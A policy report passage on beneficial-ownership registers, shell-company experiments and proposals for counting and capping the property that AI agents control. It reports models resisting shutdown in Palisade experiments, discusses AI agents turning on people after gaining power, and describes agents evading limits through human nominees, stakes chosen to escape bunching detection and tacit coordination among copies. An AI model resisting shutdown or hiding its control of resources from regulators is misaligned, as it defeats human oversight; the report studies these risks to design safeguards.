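Salvador's *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026) reports that 88.1 percent of companies had met the identity-check requirements by November 11, 2026, and another 11.4 percent were on a route to compliance or enforcement. The Insolvency Service had announced its first prosecutions that September in *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). Companies House plans to mark the public entries of companies that miss their deadlines.

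The checks have also exposed errors. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports more than 12 million verified appointments (one person's role in one company), over 75,000 corrections to personal data and 14,000 inaccurate addresses for beneficial owners. The corrections equal about 0.6 percent of the appointments. They are weak evidence of how much ownership is hidden, because a misspelled name is usually a mistake and a nominee can give a correct name, birthday and address.

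### The European Union: who may look?

In the European Union, the main dispute has been about access to the registers. A 2015 directive required member states to create them and open them to people with a "legitimate interest", which it left undefined. A 2018 directive opened them to everyone. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down public access, ruling that it interfered too much with owners' privacy because an unlimited number of people could learn about their finances.

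At least eight countries suspended public access immediately, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). Fourteen formally kept it, but journalists and campaigners there often had to pay fees, identify themselves or download entries one at a time. A plaintiff in the case had argued that public registers could lead to kidnappings by revealing owners' wealth and addresses. Transparency International EU considers this fear overstated, since registers show neither a person's net worth nor what a company owns. It also points out that public access let its Czech branch use Slovakia's register in 2018 to show that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company.

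The Court of Justice of the European Union extended its reasoning to shareholders in September 2026. Seventeen minority shareholders had challenged a Latvian law that put the names, contact details and holdings of all shareholders in public limited companies online, where anyone could download them in bulk without giving a name. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026) concluded that EU data protection law forbids such unconditional access, even to fight money laundering or enforce sanctions. States could pursue those aims less intrusively by limiting access to people with a legitimate interest.

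A new directive, the sixth on money laundering, builds on that compromise and recognises journalists and civil-society groups as having such an interest. Many governments have been slow to apply it. On September 25, 2026, the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 member states that had missed deadlines on access or failed to report their measures, and gave them until November 25 to reply (Abbott Pugh (2026), in *Two months on*).

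A separate regulation, which will apply from July 10, 2027 (Ataoğuz, 2026, *Beneficial Ownership Transparency in the Financial Sector*), will set common rules on who counts as a beneficial owner. The threshold will be 25 percent *or more*, instead of more than 25 percent. The regulation multiplies stakes along a chain but also looks for control at each layer. Suppose a person owns 60 percent of a company that owns 30 percent of a second. Multiplying gives 18 percent, which is below the threshold, but the person still counts as a beneficial owner of the second company because they control the first, whose 30 percent stake is above the threshold.

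The limits on access also affect research, because a researcher needs the whole register at once to look for patterns in ownership, such as one person who appears behind hundreds of companies. An official looking for contractors who all serve one AI agent would need the same data.

### The United States: a register without American companies

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. It required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which would not make the data public. A beneficial owner was anyone with at least 25 percent of the ownership interests or with "substantial control". Reporting began in January 2024 and covered tens of millions of companies.

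The US requirement for domestic companies to report their beneficial owners lasted little more than a year, with interruptions. Courts blocked the rules and then restored them, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) describes the final rule, which made the exemption permanent on August 14, 2026. Only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still have to report, and they only have to name owners who are not American. FinCEN has also announced that it will delete the data Americans had already supplied.

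Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the old reporting duty a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners", according to Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026). The exemption is not based on a finding that the law was invalid. A federal appeals court upheld the Act in December 2025, and a request for Supreme Court review is pending.

If the contractor in the shop example formed the company in Delaware, nobody would now have to tell FinCEN who owns it. The company's bank would still have to ask when the company opened an account. But under a February 2026 order, the bank generally does not have to check again unless it learns something that casts doubt on the answer or its own risk procedures call for it.

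### Asking 3,800 firms for an anonymous company

The best direct evidence on whether such checks work comes from an experiment by political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. They tested corporate service providers, which set up companies for clients and are required by the international rules of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to establish who those clients are.

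In 2011 and 2012 the researchers invented 21 consultants and sent more than 7,000 emails in their names to about 3,800 firms in some 180 countries. Each consultant wanted a company that would limit tax and legal liability and keep his affairs confidential, and asked which identity documents the firm needed, if any. The researchers counted a firm as fully compliant if it asked for a certified copy of photo identification, such as a passport, and as partly compliant if it accepted an uncertified copy.

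Firms did not reply to about 61 percent of the emails. In 22 percent of the replies, the firm offered a company without asking for any identification, and in about another 26 percent it asked only for uncertified documents. So almost half of the replies fell short of the international standard. About a quarter met it, and in the rest the firm refused the business.

The researchers randomly varied the emails to test what made firms more careful. In the basic version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Other versions mentioned the FATF's rules, legal penalties or the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, or offered extra money for confidentiality. In the corruption version, the consultant came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he came from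 a country associated with terrorism and worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia.

The table gives percentages of all emails sent, based on the results given in Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*. It leaves out refusals, partial compliance and several smaller variations.

| Version of the email | Offered a company with no ID | Asked for certified ID | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
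| **Firms outside the US** | | | |
| Basic request | 8.7 | 18.9 | 44.9 |
| FATF rules | 9.0 | 16.9 | 48.6 |
| FATF rules and penalties | 7.6 | 15.9 | 49.6 |
| Extra payment | 6.0 | 14.2 | 49.9 |
| Corruption risk | 8.9 | 15.2 | 53.6 |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4 | 15.3 | 58.1 |
| **US firms** | | | |
| Basic request | 11.1 | 0.4 | 72.6 |
| FATF rules | 9.8 | 0.4 | 76.0 |
| IRS enforcement | 7.6 | 0.4 | 79.9 |
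| Corruption risk | 10.1 | 0.2 | 78.2 |
| Terrorism risk | 5.8 | 0.4 | 82.2 |

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2015), in *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law*, conclude that only the terrorism risk and the mention of the IRS reduced firms' offers of anonymous companies. Both also reduced the share of firms that asked for proper documents, because fewer firms answered. Telling firms about the international rules had no significant effect, and offering them extra money made them less likely to comply. Firms answered an apparently corrupt official less often but were no less willing to sell him an anonymous company.

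Unanswered emails are the hardest result to interpret. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), which analysed part of the same data, calls them "soft compliance" because the client does not get a company. But a firm may also ignore an email because it is busy or never works with foreigners. The random assignment helps to separate these motives. Outside the United States, the terrorism version raised the share of unanswered emails from 45 to 58 percent, so caution about terrorism explains only the 13-point increase.

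The firms' location mattered more than most of the wording in the emails. On average, a client would have had to email more than 25 firms in tax havens to get one offer of an untraceable company, but only about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. American firms rarely replied, but more than 40 percent of those that did asked for no identification. Allred and colleagues also compared firms' behaviour with the grades the FATF had given their countries. The grades for the beneficial ownership rule explained less than 4 percent of the variation in that behaviour.

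The emails measured offers, not completed sales, and some firms might have asked for a passport before taking payment. The results are still worrying for limits on AI agents, because firms offered anonymity by email and an agent can write emails at almost no cost. If each email independently has a 10 percent chance of producing an offer, ten emails give a 65 percent chance of at least one offer, and fifty give more than a 99 percent chance.

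### The experiment ten years later

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 new emails. By then many countries had tightened their laws and several had opened ownership registers.

| Result, as a share of emails | 2011–12 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for uncertified ID | 10.2% | 9.1% |
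| Asked for no ID | 8.7% | 10.0% |

Findley and colleagues warn against reading much into the small rise in the last row, because the second list of firms came from a more thorough search and the industry had changed. But the figures contain no evidence that the new laws had made anonymous companies harder to buy. The increase in refusals is the only encouraging change.

An owner with an anonymous company usually also needs a bank account. In a related experiment, the same researchers formed real shell companies, some of which looked much riskier than others, and used them to ask for accounts. They contacted 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' article *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, report that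 banks treated risky and harmless companies almost alike, and that the amount of money on offer made no difference. They suggest that banks follow routines instead of weighing each case. Treating them alike is a weakness in the current American system, which relies on banks to ask the questions about ownership that FinCEN has stopped asking.

The World Bank's *Signatures for Sale* (2022) reports that in 14 percent of active replies to the researchers' emails, the firm suggested using a nominee or a similar arrangement without being asked. A firm can offer this service and still comply with the rule on identification by keeping a copy of the client's passport in its files while somebody else's name goes on the public record.

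### Babies, circles and missing owners

Because the British register is public, outsiders can search it for entries that cannot be true. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness and volunteer data scientists from DataKind UK examined millions of records. They found about 4,000 beneficial owners recorded as under two years old. The register listed five people as controlling more than 6,000 companies between them. Thousands of companies named a foreign company as their owner, which the rules rarely allow, and hundreds belonged to circular structures in which companies appeared to own themselves. More than 300,000 companies declared that they had no beneficial owner.

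These findings showed that nobody was checking the entries, but they do not measure how often companies hid their owners, because a suspicious entry can have an innocent explanation. Someone who types the current year instead of the owner's birth year lists the owner as an infant. A company with five equal shareholders may truthfully report that nobody holds more than 25 percent. Firms that form companies in bulk sometimes name their own staff as owners until they sell the companies. Global Witness could identify records that deserved a closer look, but it would have needed the companies' own documents to tell which ones concealed an owner.

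This kind of search also misses owners who hide by naming a plausible adult with a real address, because no automatic check of the entry alone will find anything wrong. The identity checks introduced in 2025 should remove most entries that name babies or "Mr XXXXXX" as owners, but will have much less effect on nominees who use their own names.

An AI agent could avoid careless errors more reliably than a busy human. A register of AI agents' holdings should therefore compare declarations with outside records, such as those showing who paid for the shares and who can operate the bank account. Since 2020, EU banks have had to report differences between what customers tell them and what the register shows. Knobel recommends that these reports also state whether the register includes the people who manage the accounts.

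### Stakes just under the line

Some owners leave a trace when they avoid a threshold, because too many of them end up just below it. Economists call this bunching.

Suppose a country requires owners to register stakes of 25 percent or more, and researchers have complete shareholder lists. They find about 400 stakes in each one-percentage-point interval from 20 to 24 percent and from 27 to 30 percent. They find 700 between 24 and 25 percent, and 500 instead of the expected 800 between 25 and 27 percent. The 300 extra stakes just below 25 percent and the 300 missing ones just above it suggest that about 300 owners adjusted their holdings to avoid registration.

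People like round numbers, and four founders who share a company equally own exactly 25 percent each, so there would be a large peak at 25 percent even without a law. Researchers can account for this by comparing stakes before and after a rule changes, or between countries with different thresholds. The EU's new regulation will allow a before-and-after comparison because it changes the threshold from "more than 25 percent" to "25 percent or more", which brings four equal founders under the rule. If many such founders move to 24.9 percent after July 2027, the rule will probably be the reason.

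The British register of beneficial owners records stakes only in broad bands, starting with "more than 25 percent but not more than 50", and leaves out smaller stakes unless their holders have control in another way. Researchers looking for a cluster of stakes at 24 percent, just below the threshold, therefore have to use the separate lists of shareholders.

A 2010 study of American tax returns by the economist Emmanuel Saez found a cluster of incomes at the point where a credit for low earners first reaches its maximum. The cluster consisted mainly of self-employed people, whose incomes no employer reports to the government. At least some of them had probably changed what they reported rather than how much they worked. Declared ownership stakes can be misreported in the same way if nobody checks them.

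Bunching reveals only small adjustments near the ownership threshold. The sanctioned Russian owners who cut their stakes to about 49 percent would add to a cluster just below a 50 percent threshold. An owner who put the whole stake in a nephew's name would not, because their recorded stake would be zero. An AI agent that knew about the method could avoid creating a cluster by choosing stakes of 11, 17 and 22 percent for its contractors.

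### From detected cases to a true rate

Authorities usually know only how many cases they have found, which depends on how many people evade the rules and on how likely each of them is to be caught:

cases found = number of evaders × chance of detection

Suppose officials find 500 false declarations among a million companies. That count is consistent with 1,000 evaders, or 0.1 percent of companies, if officials catch half of them, and with 50,000 evaders, or 5 percent of companies, if officials catch only 1 percent of them.

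Detected cases also differ from hidden ones. Officials find evaders who make mistakes, quarrel with their nominees or have a rival who can afford to sue. Transparency International EU quotes a World Bank finding that 70 percent of grand corruption cases involved anonymously owned companies. That is a good reason to investigate such companies, but it does not measure the share of them that are corrupt, which could be below 1 percent.

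Statistics also often mix events that have little in common. Suppose an owner holds 30 percent of a company in a country where the threshold for declaring a holding is 25 percent. The owner might sell 6 percent to an independent buyer, which is lawful and leaves nothing to declare. The owner might keep the shares and declare them three weeks late, which breaks the law but conceals the holding only briefly. Or the owner might transfer 6 percent to a cousin who votes as the owner instructs. The sale and the transfer look the same in the share register, but only the transfer hides the owner's continuing control of the shares.

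Changes that follow the introduction of a register are also hard to interpret. In 2020, the year after Luxembourg set up its register of beneficial owners, more companies left the country's company register than joined it, for the first time in its history. Transparency International EU treats this as a sign of how secretive the financial centre had been. Some owners probably did leave to avoid being named, but others may have closed dormant companies that were no longer worth the paperwork, and the total does not distinguish between the two.

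Leaks show what a secretive firm's clients wanted to hide, including clients nobody suspected. The Panama Papers of 2016, from the law firm Mossack Fonseca, covered more than 214,000 offshore entities and exposed over 140 public officials. Researchers can produce estimates by matching leaks with official records. Annette Alstadsæter, Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman did this for Scandinavia, using leaks from Mossack Fonseca and HSBC's Swiss bank. They estimated in 2019 that the richest 0.01 percent of households there evaded about a quarter of the taxes they owed. But each leak covers only one firm's clients, so the economists had to assume that those clients resembled the clients of other such firms to reach a figure for everyone.

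Random audits avoid this bias. If investigators picked 2,000 companies at random, examined each one thoroughly and found 40 false declarations, they could estimate a rate of 2 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way. That would still be a minimum, since investigators miss some false declarations. The IRS audits random taxpayers to estimate tax evasion, and a 2021 study by John Guyton and colleagues found that these audits detected little of rich people's evasion through offshore accounts and layered businesses. Ownership audits would probably miss similar arrangements unless investigators could obtain bank records and contracts from abroad.

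The email experiment also avoids relying on detected cases, but by creating its own. It gives a reliable estimate of how easily a client can buy anonymity, but not of how many clients want to. A country where every firm sells anonymous companies could have few hidden owners if few people ask for such companies. The number of hidden owners could grow quickly if AI agents began asking for them.

Regulators could use both methods for AI agents. They could choose operators at random and trace their agents' payments, messages and contracts to estimate how much undeclared control exists. They could also have their own agents pose as customers and try to form a company under a nominee, then count how many service providers and banks refuse. Regulators would have to repeat such tests often, because a rate that researchers measured for human clients in 2021 may be a poor guide to the rate for agents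 in 2027.

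## Who or what counts as one AI agent

A securities regulator adds up one investor's shares, the FCC adds up the households one broadcaster can reach, and a company register lists one company's owners. Officials can do this only if they can tell one holder from another. People have bodies and birth dates to identify them, and companies have registration numbers, but AI agents have nothing equivalent.

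Suppose the shop's agent starts 12 copies of itself to compare suppliers, and some of them consult a model from another developer. Most of the copies stop by the evening. The next week the agent's developer updates its model, and the operator rewrites the agent's instructions. If the $10,000 monthly limit applies separately to the agent and each copy, they can spend $130,000 in total. If it applies to the operator, they can spend $10,000 in total. If it applies to the model, thousands of unrelated shops that use it have to share $10,000.

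*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives six reasons why AI agents are hard to count. Copies can work in swarms, and models from different developers can work together. An operator can replace an agent's parts one at a time until nothing of the original remains. Some copies last minutes and others last years. Copying may reproduce only the model or also its instructions and memories, so it can be unclear which copy continues the original. Nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its internal numbers, so outsiders have to infer them from its behaviour, which can be misleading.

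### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity links an AI's action to the human responsible for it, much as a bank's identity checks link an account to a customer. "Thick" identity picks out the AI system that acted. That system may consist of many copies and several models, as long as they pursue the same stable goals.

In their opening story, set in 2030, a householder lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which bring in models from other companies, and one of the agents uses a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI calls three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. The FBI needs thin identity to hold a human responsible, and thick identity to stop the same group of agents from doing it again.

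Some legal scholars think thin identity is enough. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin, who sees the key question as how to allocate rights and duties among human beings. They reply that if a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse to hold only Wal-Mart liable, because the employee could have prevented the harm by not committing it. Similarly, an AI agent's operator may take reasonable care and still be unable to foresee or check every decision the agent makes. Arbel and colleagues therefore think the law should also be able to penalise the agent, for example by taking away money it needs for its goals.

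Such a penalty works only if it falls on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If each twin cares only about herself, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty. If both are content as long as either succeeds, Anna will take the blame and give her own assets to Betty before a court can seize them. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

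If two AI agents are each content for the other to hold property, a separate cap on each only makes them divide it. Some evidence suggests that models distinguish between losing one copy and losing the last. In experiments by Palisade Research, some models resisted shutdown more often when told that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But that wording also made the shutdown sound more drastic, which may explain the result equally well.

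Thin identity would be enough to add up what one operator's agents hold, but not enough in the shop example, because the warehouse's agent has a different operator. An official who traced the $50,000 to the warehouse firm would find the legal owner but not the agent that decides how to use the money.

### Corporations for AI agents to run

Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The owners would have to disclose their names, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, with the usual exceptions for fraud and for companies with too little capital.

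The corporation would act through digital signatures. When the owners set it up, they would give an AI manager a private key, a secret code that produces signatures nobody else can forge. The manager could issue narrower permissions to other AIs, letting one copy inspect network settings but not change them and another spend up to $100. A public registry would store the matching public keys, so a bank or supplier could check a signature and its limits in a fraction of a second.

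Any act signed with a valid key would legally be the corporation's own. The bank would not need to know whether today's agent was the same as yesterday's, and the corporation could not blame a sub-agent for exceeding its instructions. An investigator could trace a purchase through the signatures to the manager and the human owners.

This takes care of thin identity. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on the effects of controlling property, in four steps:

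1. An AI agent needs resources, above all computing power, to achieve almost any goal.
2. The AI that holds a corporation's main key can lose everything if it shares the key with an AI that has other goals.
3. It will therefore give broad powers only to AIs that share its goals, and narrow powers to the rest.
4. Managers who misjudge this will see their corporations run out of money, so the surviving corporations will tend to be those that pursue one coherent set of goals.

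A-corps would give AIs a reason to work out for themselves which of them belong together, so regulators would not have to. Arbel and colleagues call A-corps "markets for personal identity".

The argument is plausible for what happens inside a corporation. Human founders also choose partners they trust and limit what new employees can sign. But competition works slowly and rewards profit more directly than coherence, and a rich owner can fund a badly run corporation for years. The owner can also withdraw the profits, which weakens the link between good management and the resources an AI can use. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a sensible owner might let the AIs spend some of the money on their own goals.

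A cap raises a more serious problem, because even if every corporation contained only one set of goals, the same goals could be behind many corporations. If the law capped each A-corp at $1 million, a group of like-minded agents that wanted to control $20 million would need 20 corporations. At $500 each, the formation fees would come to $10,000, or 0.05 percent of the $20 million. Arbel and colleagues expect registration costs, capital requirements and the inconvenience of running many entities to discourage this. These deterrents may be enough when splitting brings little benefit, but a cap would make splitting much more valuable.

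The public list of owners would show if one person owned all 20 corporations. If 20 nominees owned them, officials would still have to find out who was behind the nominees, a problem that registers of beneficial owners have not solved. Signatures would still help in the shop example, since the agent would have had to sign the $1,000 payment to the contractor. Officials could not trace the agent past that payment, because the contractor votes and signs as a human.

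### Sudden betrayal, wealth and track records

An AI might behave well for years and then turn against people once it had enough power. Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would make this easier by letting AIs accumulate property. They reply that AIs with bad goals would seek resources anyway, and that it is better if they do so where courts can see and confiscate what they acquire. An AI with a legal way to pursue its goals would also have more to lose by rebelling. Other A-corps that profit from trade and order would have a reason to stop a rebel. The tools A-corps developed to monitor their own sub-agents could also help humans monitor the A-corps.

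Visible holdings are an advantage over secret accounts, but confiscation works only if a court acts before the agent moves the money, and an agent planning a betrayal can choose when to act. The expectation that other A-corps would resist also assumes that they have different goals. If most of them ran on the same model, the flaw that led one to rebel could affect many at once. Arbel and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could require developers to vary how they train their models, which would reduce this risk.

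They also respond to the fear that A-corps would come to own much of the economy. They argue that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to a few technology companies instead. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and voters could ban them from critical sectors. This assumes that A-corps and their owners could not use their wealth to gain much political influence. Broadcasters won waivers and then a vote to repeal their own cap, so a limit on A-corps would need protection from the companies it restricts.

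They suggest that a licensing system could tie an A-corp's permitted size to its record of trustworthiness. Suppose a new A-corp could control $1 million and the limit doubled after every year without a violation. After ten clean years, it could control just over $1 billion. This schedule would limit the damage a new, careless agent could do. But an agent waiting to betray its owners would also have ten clean years, so good behaviour with $1 million is weak evidence of how an agent will behave with $1 billion.

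It is also unclear whose record would count. If the owner replaced the model in the ninth year, the A-corp would keep a reputation that a different model had earned. Regulators could restart the record after each major model change, but developers release new models so often that few A-corps would ever grow. A more practical rule might let the A-corp keep part of its limit and restore the rest after the new model passed an audit.

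### Companies with no human in control

Knobel, in an article for the Tax Justice Network, approaches the problem from the rules on beneficial ownership, which require a human name. The article describes four ways in which AI could be involved:

1. A human controls a company and uses AI to invent a false identity for registering it.
2. A human controls many companies, and AI designs and registers them automatically.
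3. A person or firm registers a company but lets only an AI control it.
4. An AI both registers the company and controls it.

Inventing an owner is like using a nominee who does not exist. Automatic registration is like the old practice of forming companies in bulk to sell later. Registrars could ask applicants to prove they are human, for example by solving the picture puzzles used on websites, but Knobel expects that AI may learn to solve these.

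A new difficulty arises when an AI controls a company. Knobel excludes simple programs, because someone who writes a program to buy gold below one price and sell it above another still controls what it does. But when an AI agent makes its own decisions, a founder who has no technical knowledge and only paid for the service might have no influence over the company. And if someone asked an AI to make money and it formed a company on its own initiative, that person might not even own the company.

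Knobel proposes testing for benefits as well as ownership and control, so that any human who gains from an AI-run company, especially financially, counts as a beneficial owner. Colombia's definition of a beneficial owner already includes benefits such as the right to dividends. Registrars would need to know about a company's assets, bank accounts and payments, and could then hold at least one human liable for harm.

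This would work well for a person who lets an AI run a business and lives on the profits, but it depends on Knobel's assumption that humans will keep trying to collect the gains. Suppose the contractor's company in the shop example never paid a dividend and spent all its income on computing power, new stock and fees for more contractors. Its suppliers, contractors and customers would all benefit a little, but none of them would control it. Hundreds of these people would meet a broad benefits test, and nobody would meet one limited to dividends.

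Under existing international rules, a bank that cannot find anyone who owns or controls a company records the senior manager instead. In this case that would be the contractor, who follows the agent's instructions. A limit on AI agents would be more useful if it treated the absence of a human beneficiary as a warning sign. A registrar could give such a company a deadline to name a person who can shut its agent down and who accepts liability for it, and could dissolve the company if nobody came forward.

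### Delaware's proposal and its rivals

Delaware's draft bill on AI-run companies is the most detailed official plan so far. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) explains that an artificial intelligence company, or AIC, would have a single owner, who must keep it adequately funded. The owner would be liable for its debts only after underfunding it or using it for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership behind the plan and so has an interest in its success.

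AICs could operate only within a 30-month test programme. They would have to keep a log, stay out of banking and tell their business partners that they were experimental. Under the June draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a committee that includes the attorney general and the chief justice would normally decide on each application within 30 days. Applicants would have to swear that they could terminate the agent and open their records to audit, including all of the agent's inputs and outputs.

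An auditor with those records could see whom an agent instructs, which is the most important evidence for a control test. But committee members would have to keep the records confidential, and Quinn reports that the bill would exempt many of the records from Delaware's freedom of information law. The plan is also weak on thin identity, because applicants must be Delaware companies or other legal entities, not individuals, and the application form is not required to ask for their beneficial owners.

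An AIC could also have layers of companies below it. The bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware, "Anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company." If that includes owning subsidiaries, officials would have to trace an AIC's holdings through them, as they do for any holding company.

The proposal has attracted opposition before reaching the legislature. On October 26, 2026, James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Argentina also has a proposal, for "non-human corporations". The Argentine proposal's value for a control test would depend on whether each corporation had to name an owner whom officials could trace.

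Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, recommends a two-tier structure in which an AI runs an operating company with a fixed purpose, and a holding company under human control owns that company. This would make attribution simple, because everything the operating company held would also count as the holding company's. Whether humans really had control would depend on how often they refused what the AI proposed. A pilot with limited companies in the European Union is under development.

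Some American states have instead barred legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or managers. These laws keep responsibility with humans, but they do little to limit control. The shop's agent could direct the contractor's company just as easily in Idaho, because it owns nothing and holds no office.

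### Registration binds those who register

An agent or operator with something to hide can stay out of any of the schemes for registering AI agents. Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to prefer registered agents, because they could sue an A-corp that broke a contract. But they give four reasons why this preference would not be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with its operator. Some agents would present false credentials. Some customers, such as money launderers, prefer anonymity, and others would avoid asking whether an agent is registered.

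They therefore want the law eventually to require any AI agent that takes significant actions in public to be registered, and businesses to check that it is. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agent caused. A lighter version would cover only sectors such as finance and health care. Registration would work best where an agent needs a bank, a cloud provider or a large platform. It would not work against an agent that pays a human to sign up on its behalf, since the business would see only a human customer.

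In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain that current identity protocols for AI agents can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the authority to grant the permission. They propose a registry that ties every AI system to an identified legal person, with rules that software checks before each action. They list participants outside the framework as one of its limits.

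### Acting alike without an agreement

Even a complete registry would not settle which agents to count together. Securities law treats investors as a group if they have at least an informal understanding, and bank law requires them to take part knowingly in a common effort. Copies of one AI model may act alike without any understanding. If a thousand copies receive similar instructions and the same news, many may buy the same shares on the same day without communicating.

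Several recent experiments tested how well AI models coordinate without communicating. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play about 53,000 one-round games. They told each copy only the rules and that the other players ran on the same model. In one game, two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, the first player gets 3 points and the second gets 2. If both choose B, the first gets 2 and the second gets 3. If they choose differently, neither gets any points.

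The benchmark was a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In this game, players who randomise independently in equilibrium choose the same letter 48 percent of the time and average 1.2 points each. Two copies that both settle on A do much better. The researchers scored the benchmark as 0 and the best joint outcome as 1.

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven kinds of two-player game, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. The 11 smaller models, whose weights are public, scored lower. Several of them scored close to the worst possible result when the two copies had to choose different actions, because the copies tended to choose the same one. In games between teams of two or three, most of the smaller models fell below the benchmark once each player had three options. The Google and OpenAI models did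 not play the team games because running them would have cost too much.

These results suggest that copies can vote the same way more easily than they can divide up a task. Splitting a purchase among several accounts so that each stays below 5 percent is the harder kind of task, and weaker models would probably need to exchange messages to do it, which would leave evidence. The models were also told that they were playing against copies of themselves, which an agent trading on a stock market would not normally know.

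Agents can divide tasks more easily if they communicate a little. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) placed agents on a grid where each had to pick a goal. The agents first exchanged rankings of the goals. When two wanted the same goal, each separately named the agent that should have it. With five of the seven models, both named the same agent at the first attempt in more than 90 percent of these conflicts, and with the best model they did so in 99 percent. An official looking for an agreement between such agents would find only the rankings they exchanged.

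Even different models can agree. People who cannot communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever option stands out, such as a famous landmark for a meeting place. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tested more than 20 models on this kind of coordination and found that they often matched or outperformed humans. The models consistently failed when the obvious answer depended on common sense about numbers or on subtle cultural knowledge.

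In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents worked on their own tasks and had access to a common data store that nobody had told them was shared. In the main test, agents from the GPT-5.4 family saved their half of the work there in 48 of 50 trials and read another agent's result in all 50. How often agents did this varied between models and depended partly on a general instruction about how to work. According to the study, its results do not show that the agents intended to coordinate.

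A test that requires proof of a common intention could miss agents that in practice work as one. But identical behaviour does not prove common control. A thousand people who each ask the same model for a cautious investment may all end up with the same fund, even though none of them controls the others' money.

### Four ways to add agents together

Lawmakers could count several AI agents as one if they have the same operator, model, instruction or source of money. The table applies each method to the shop example, in which the agent can direct $50,000 in the warehouse's account and $200,000 in the contractor's company, a total of $250,000 held in other names.

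| What the test adds together | How much of the $250,000 it finds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Everything held by one operator's agents | None | The agent can work through another firm's agent or a human |
| Everything held by agents that run on one model | $50,000, if the two agents use the same model | It joins thousands of unconnected users |
| Everything that follows one agent's instructions | All of it | Officials need the messages and proof that the recipients obeyed |
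| Everything that the same money paid for | $200,000, if paying for a company's shares counts as owning the company | The warehouse's agent has its own funds |

Aggregation by operator is the easiest approach to apply, and it solves the problem of copies because all the copies and sub-agents a firm starts share one limit, however many there are and however briefly they run. A large company that runs thousands of agents for unrelated purposes might object that one limit is too low. The law could let the company apply for separate limits if it showed that the agents had separate funds, memories and instructions.

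It would be unreasonable to cap the total property managed by all agents running on the same model. If 100,000 households each let such an agent manage $20,000, the total would be $2 billion, but there might be no single household, agent or developer directing it. The total would still be worth knowing, because one faulty update could move all of that money at once. A disclosure threshold would suit this risk better than a cap. Developers could report roughly how much property agents manage on each model, and regulators could watch the largest totals much as they watch index funds.

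Instructions come closest to what a limit on control should measure, but money is easier to trace, so the two methods work best together. For example, an official who found that the shop's agent had paid for the contractor's shares would have a reason to demand the messages between them, which might then lead to the warehouse.

Regulators could also presume that AI agents act together if they share an operator, a private key, a bank account or a working memory, just as bank law presumes that close relatives act together. Running on the same model should not be enough by itself, since most agents will share a model with many unrelated agents.

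## A control test for an AI agent, worked through with numbers

The test below is an illustration devised for this report, not one taken from a statute or official proposal. Agent R and its numbers are also invented. The test combines rules that lawmakers already apply to human owners, with changes where software could easily get around the original rules.

### The draft test

The limit covers everything whose use an AI agent can direct, no matter whose name it is in. The test treats an agent, its copies and its sub-agents as one, so that copying does not multiply the limit. Six rules decide what counts:

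1. *Power to direct.* Property counts if the agent can decide how someone spends, sells or votes it. The power may come from a password, a contract or an informal understanding, and the agent need not profit from it.
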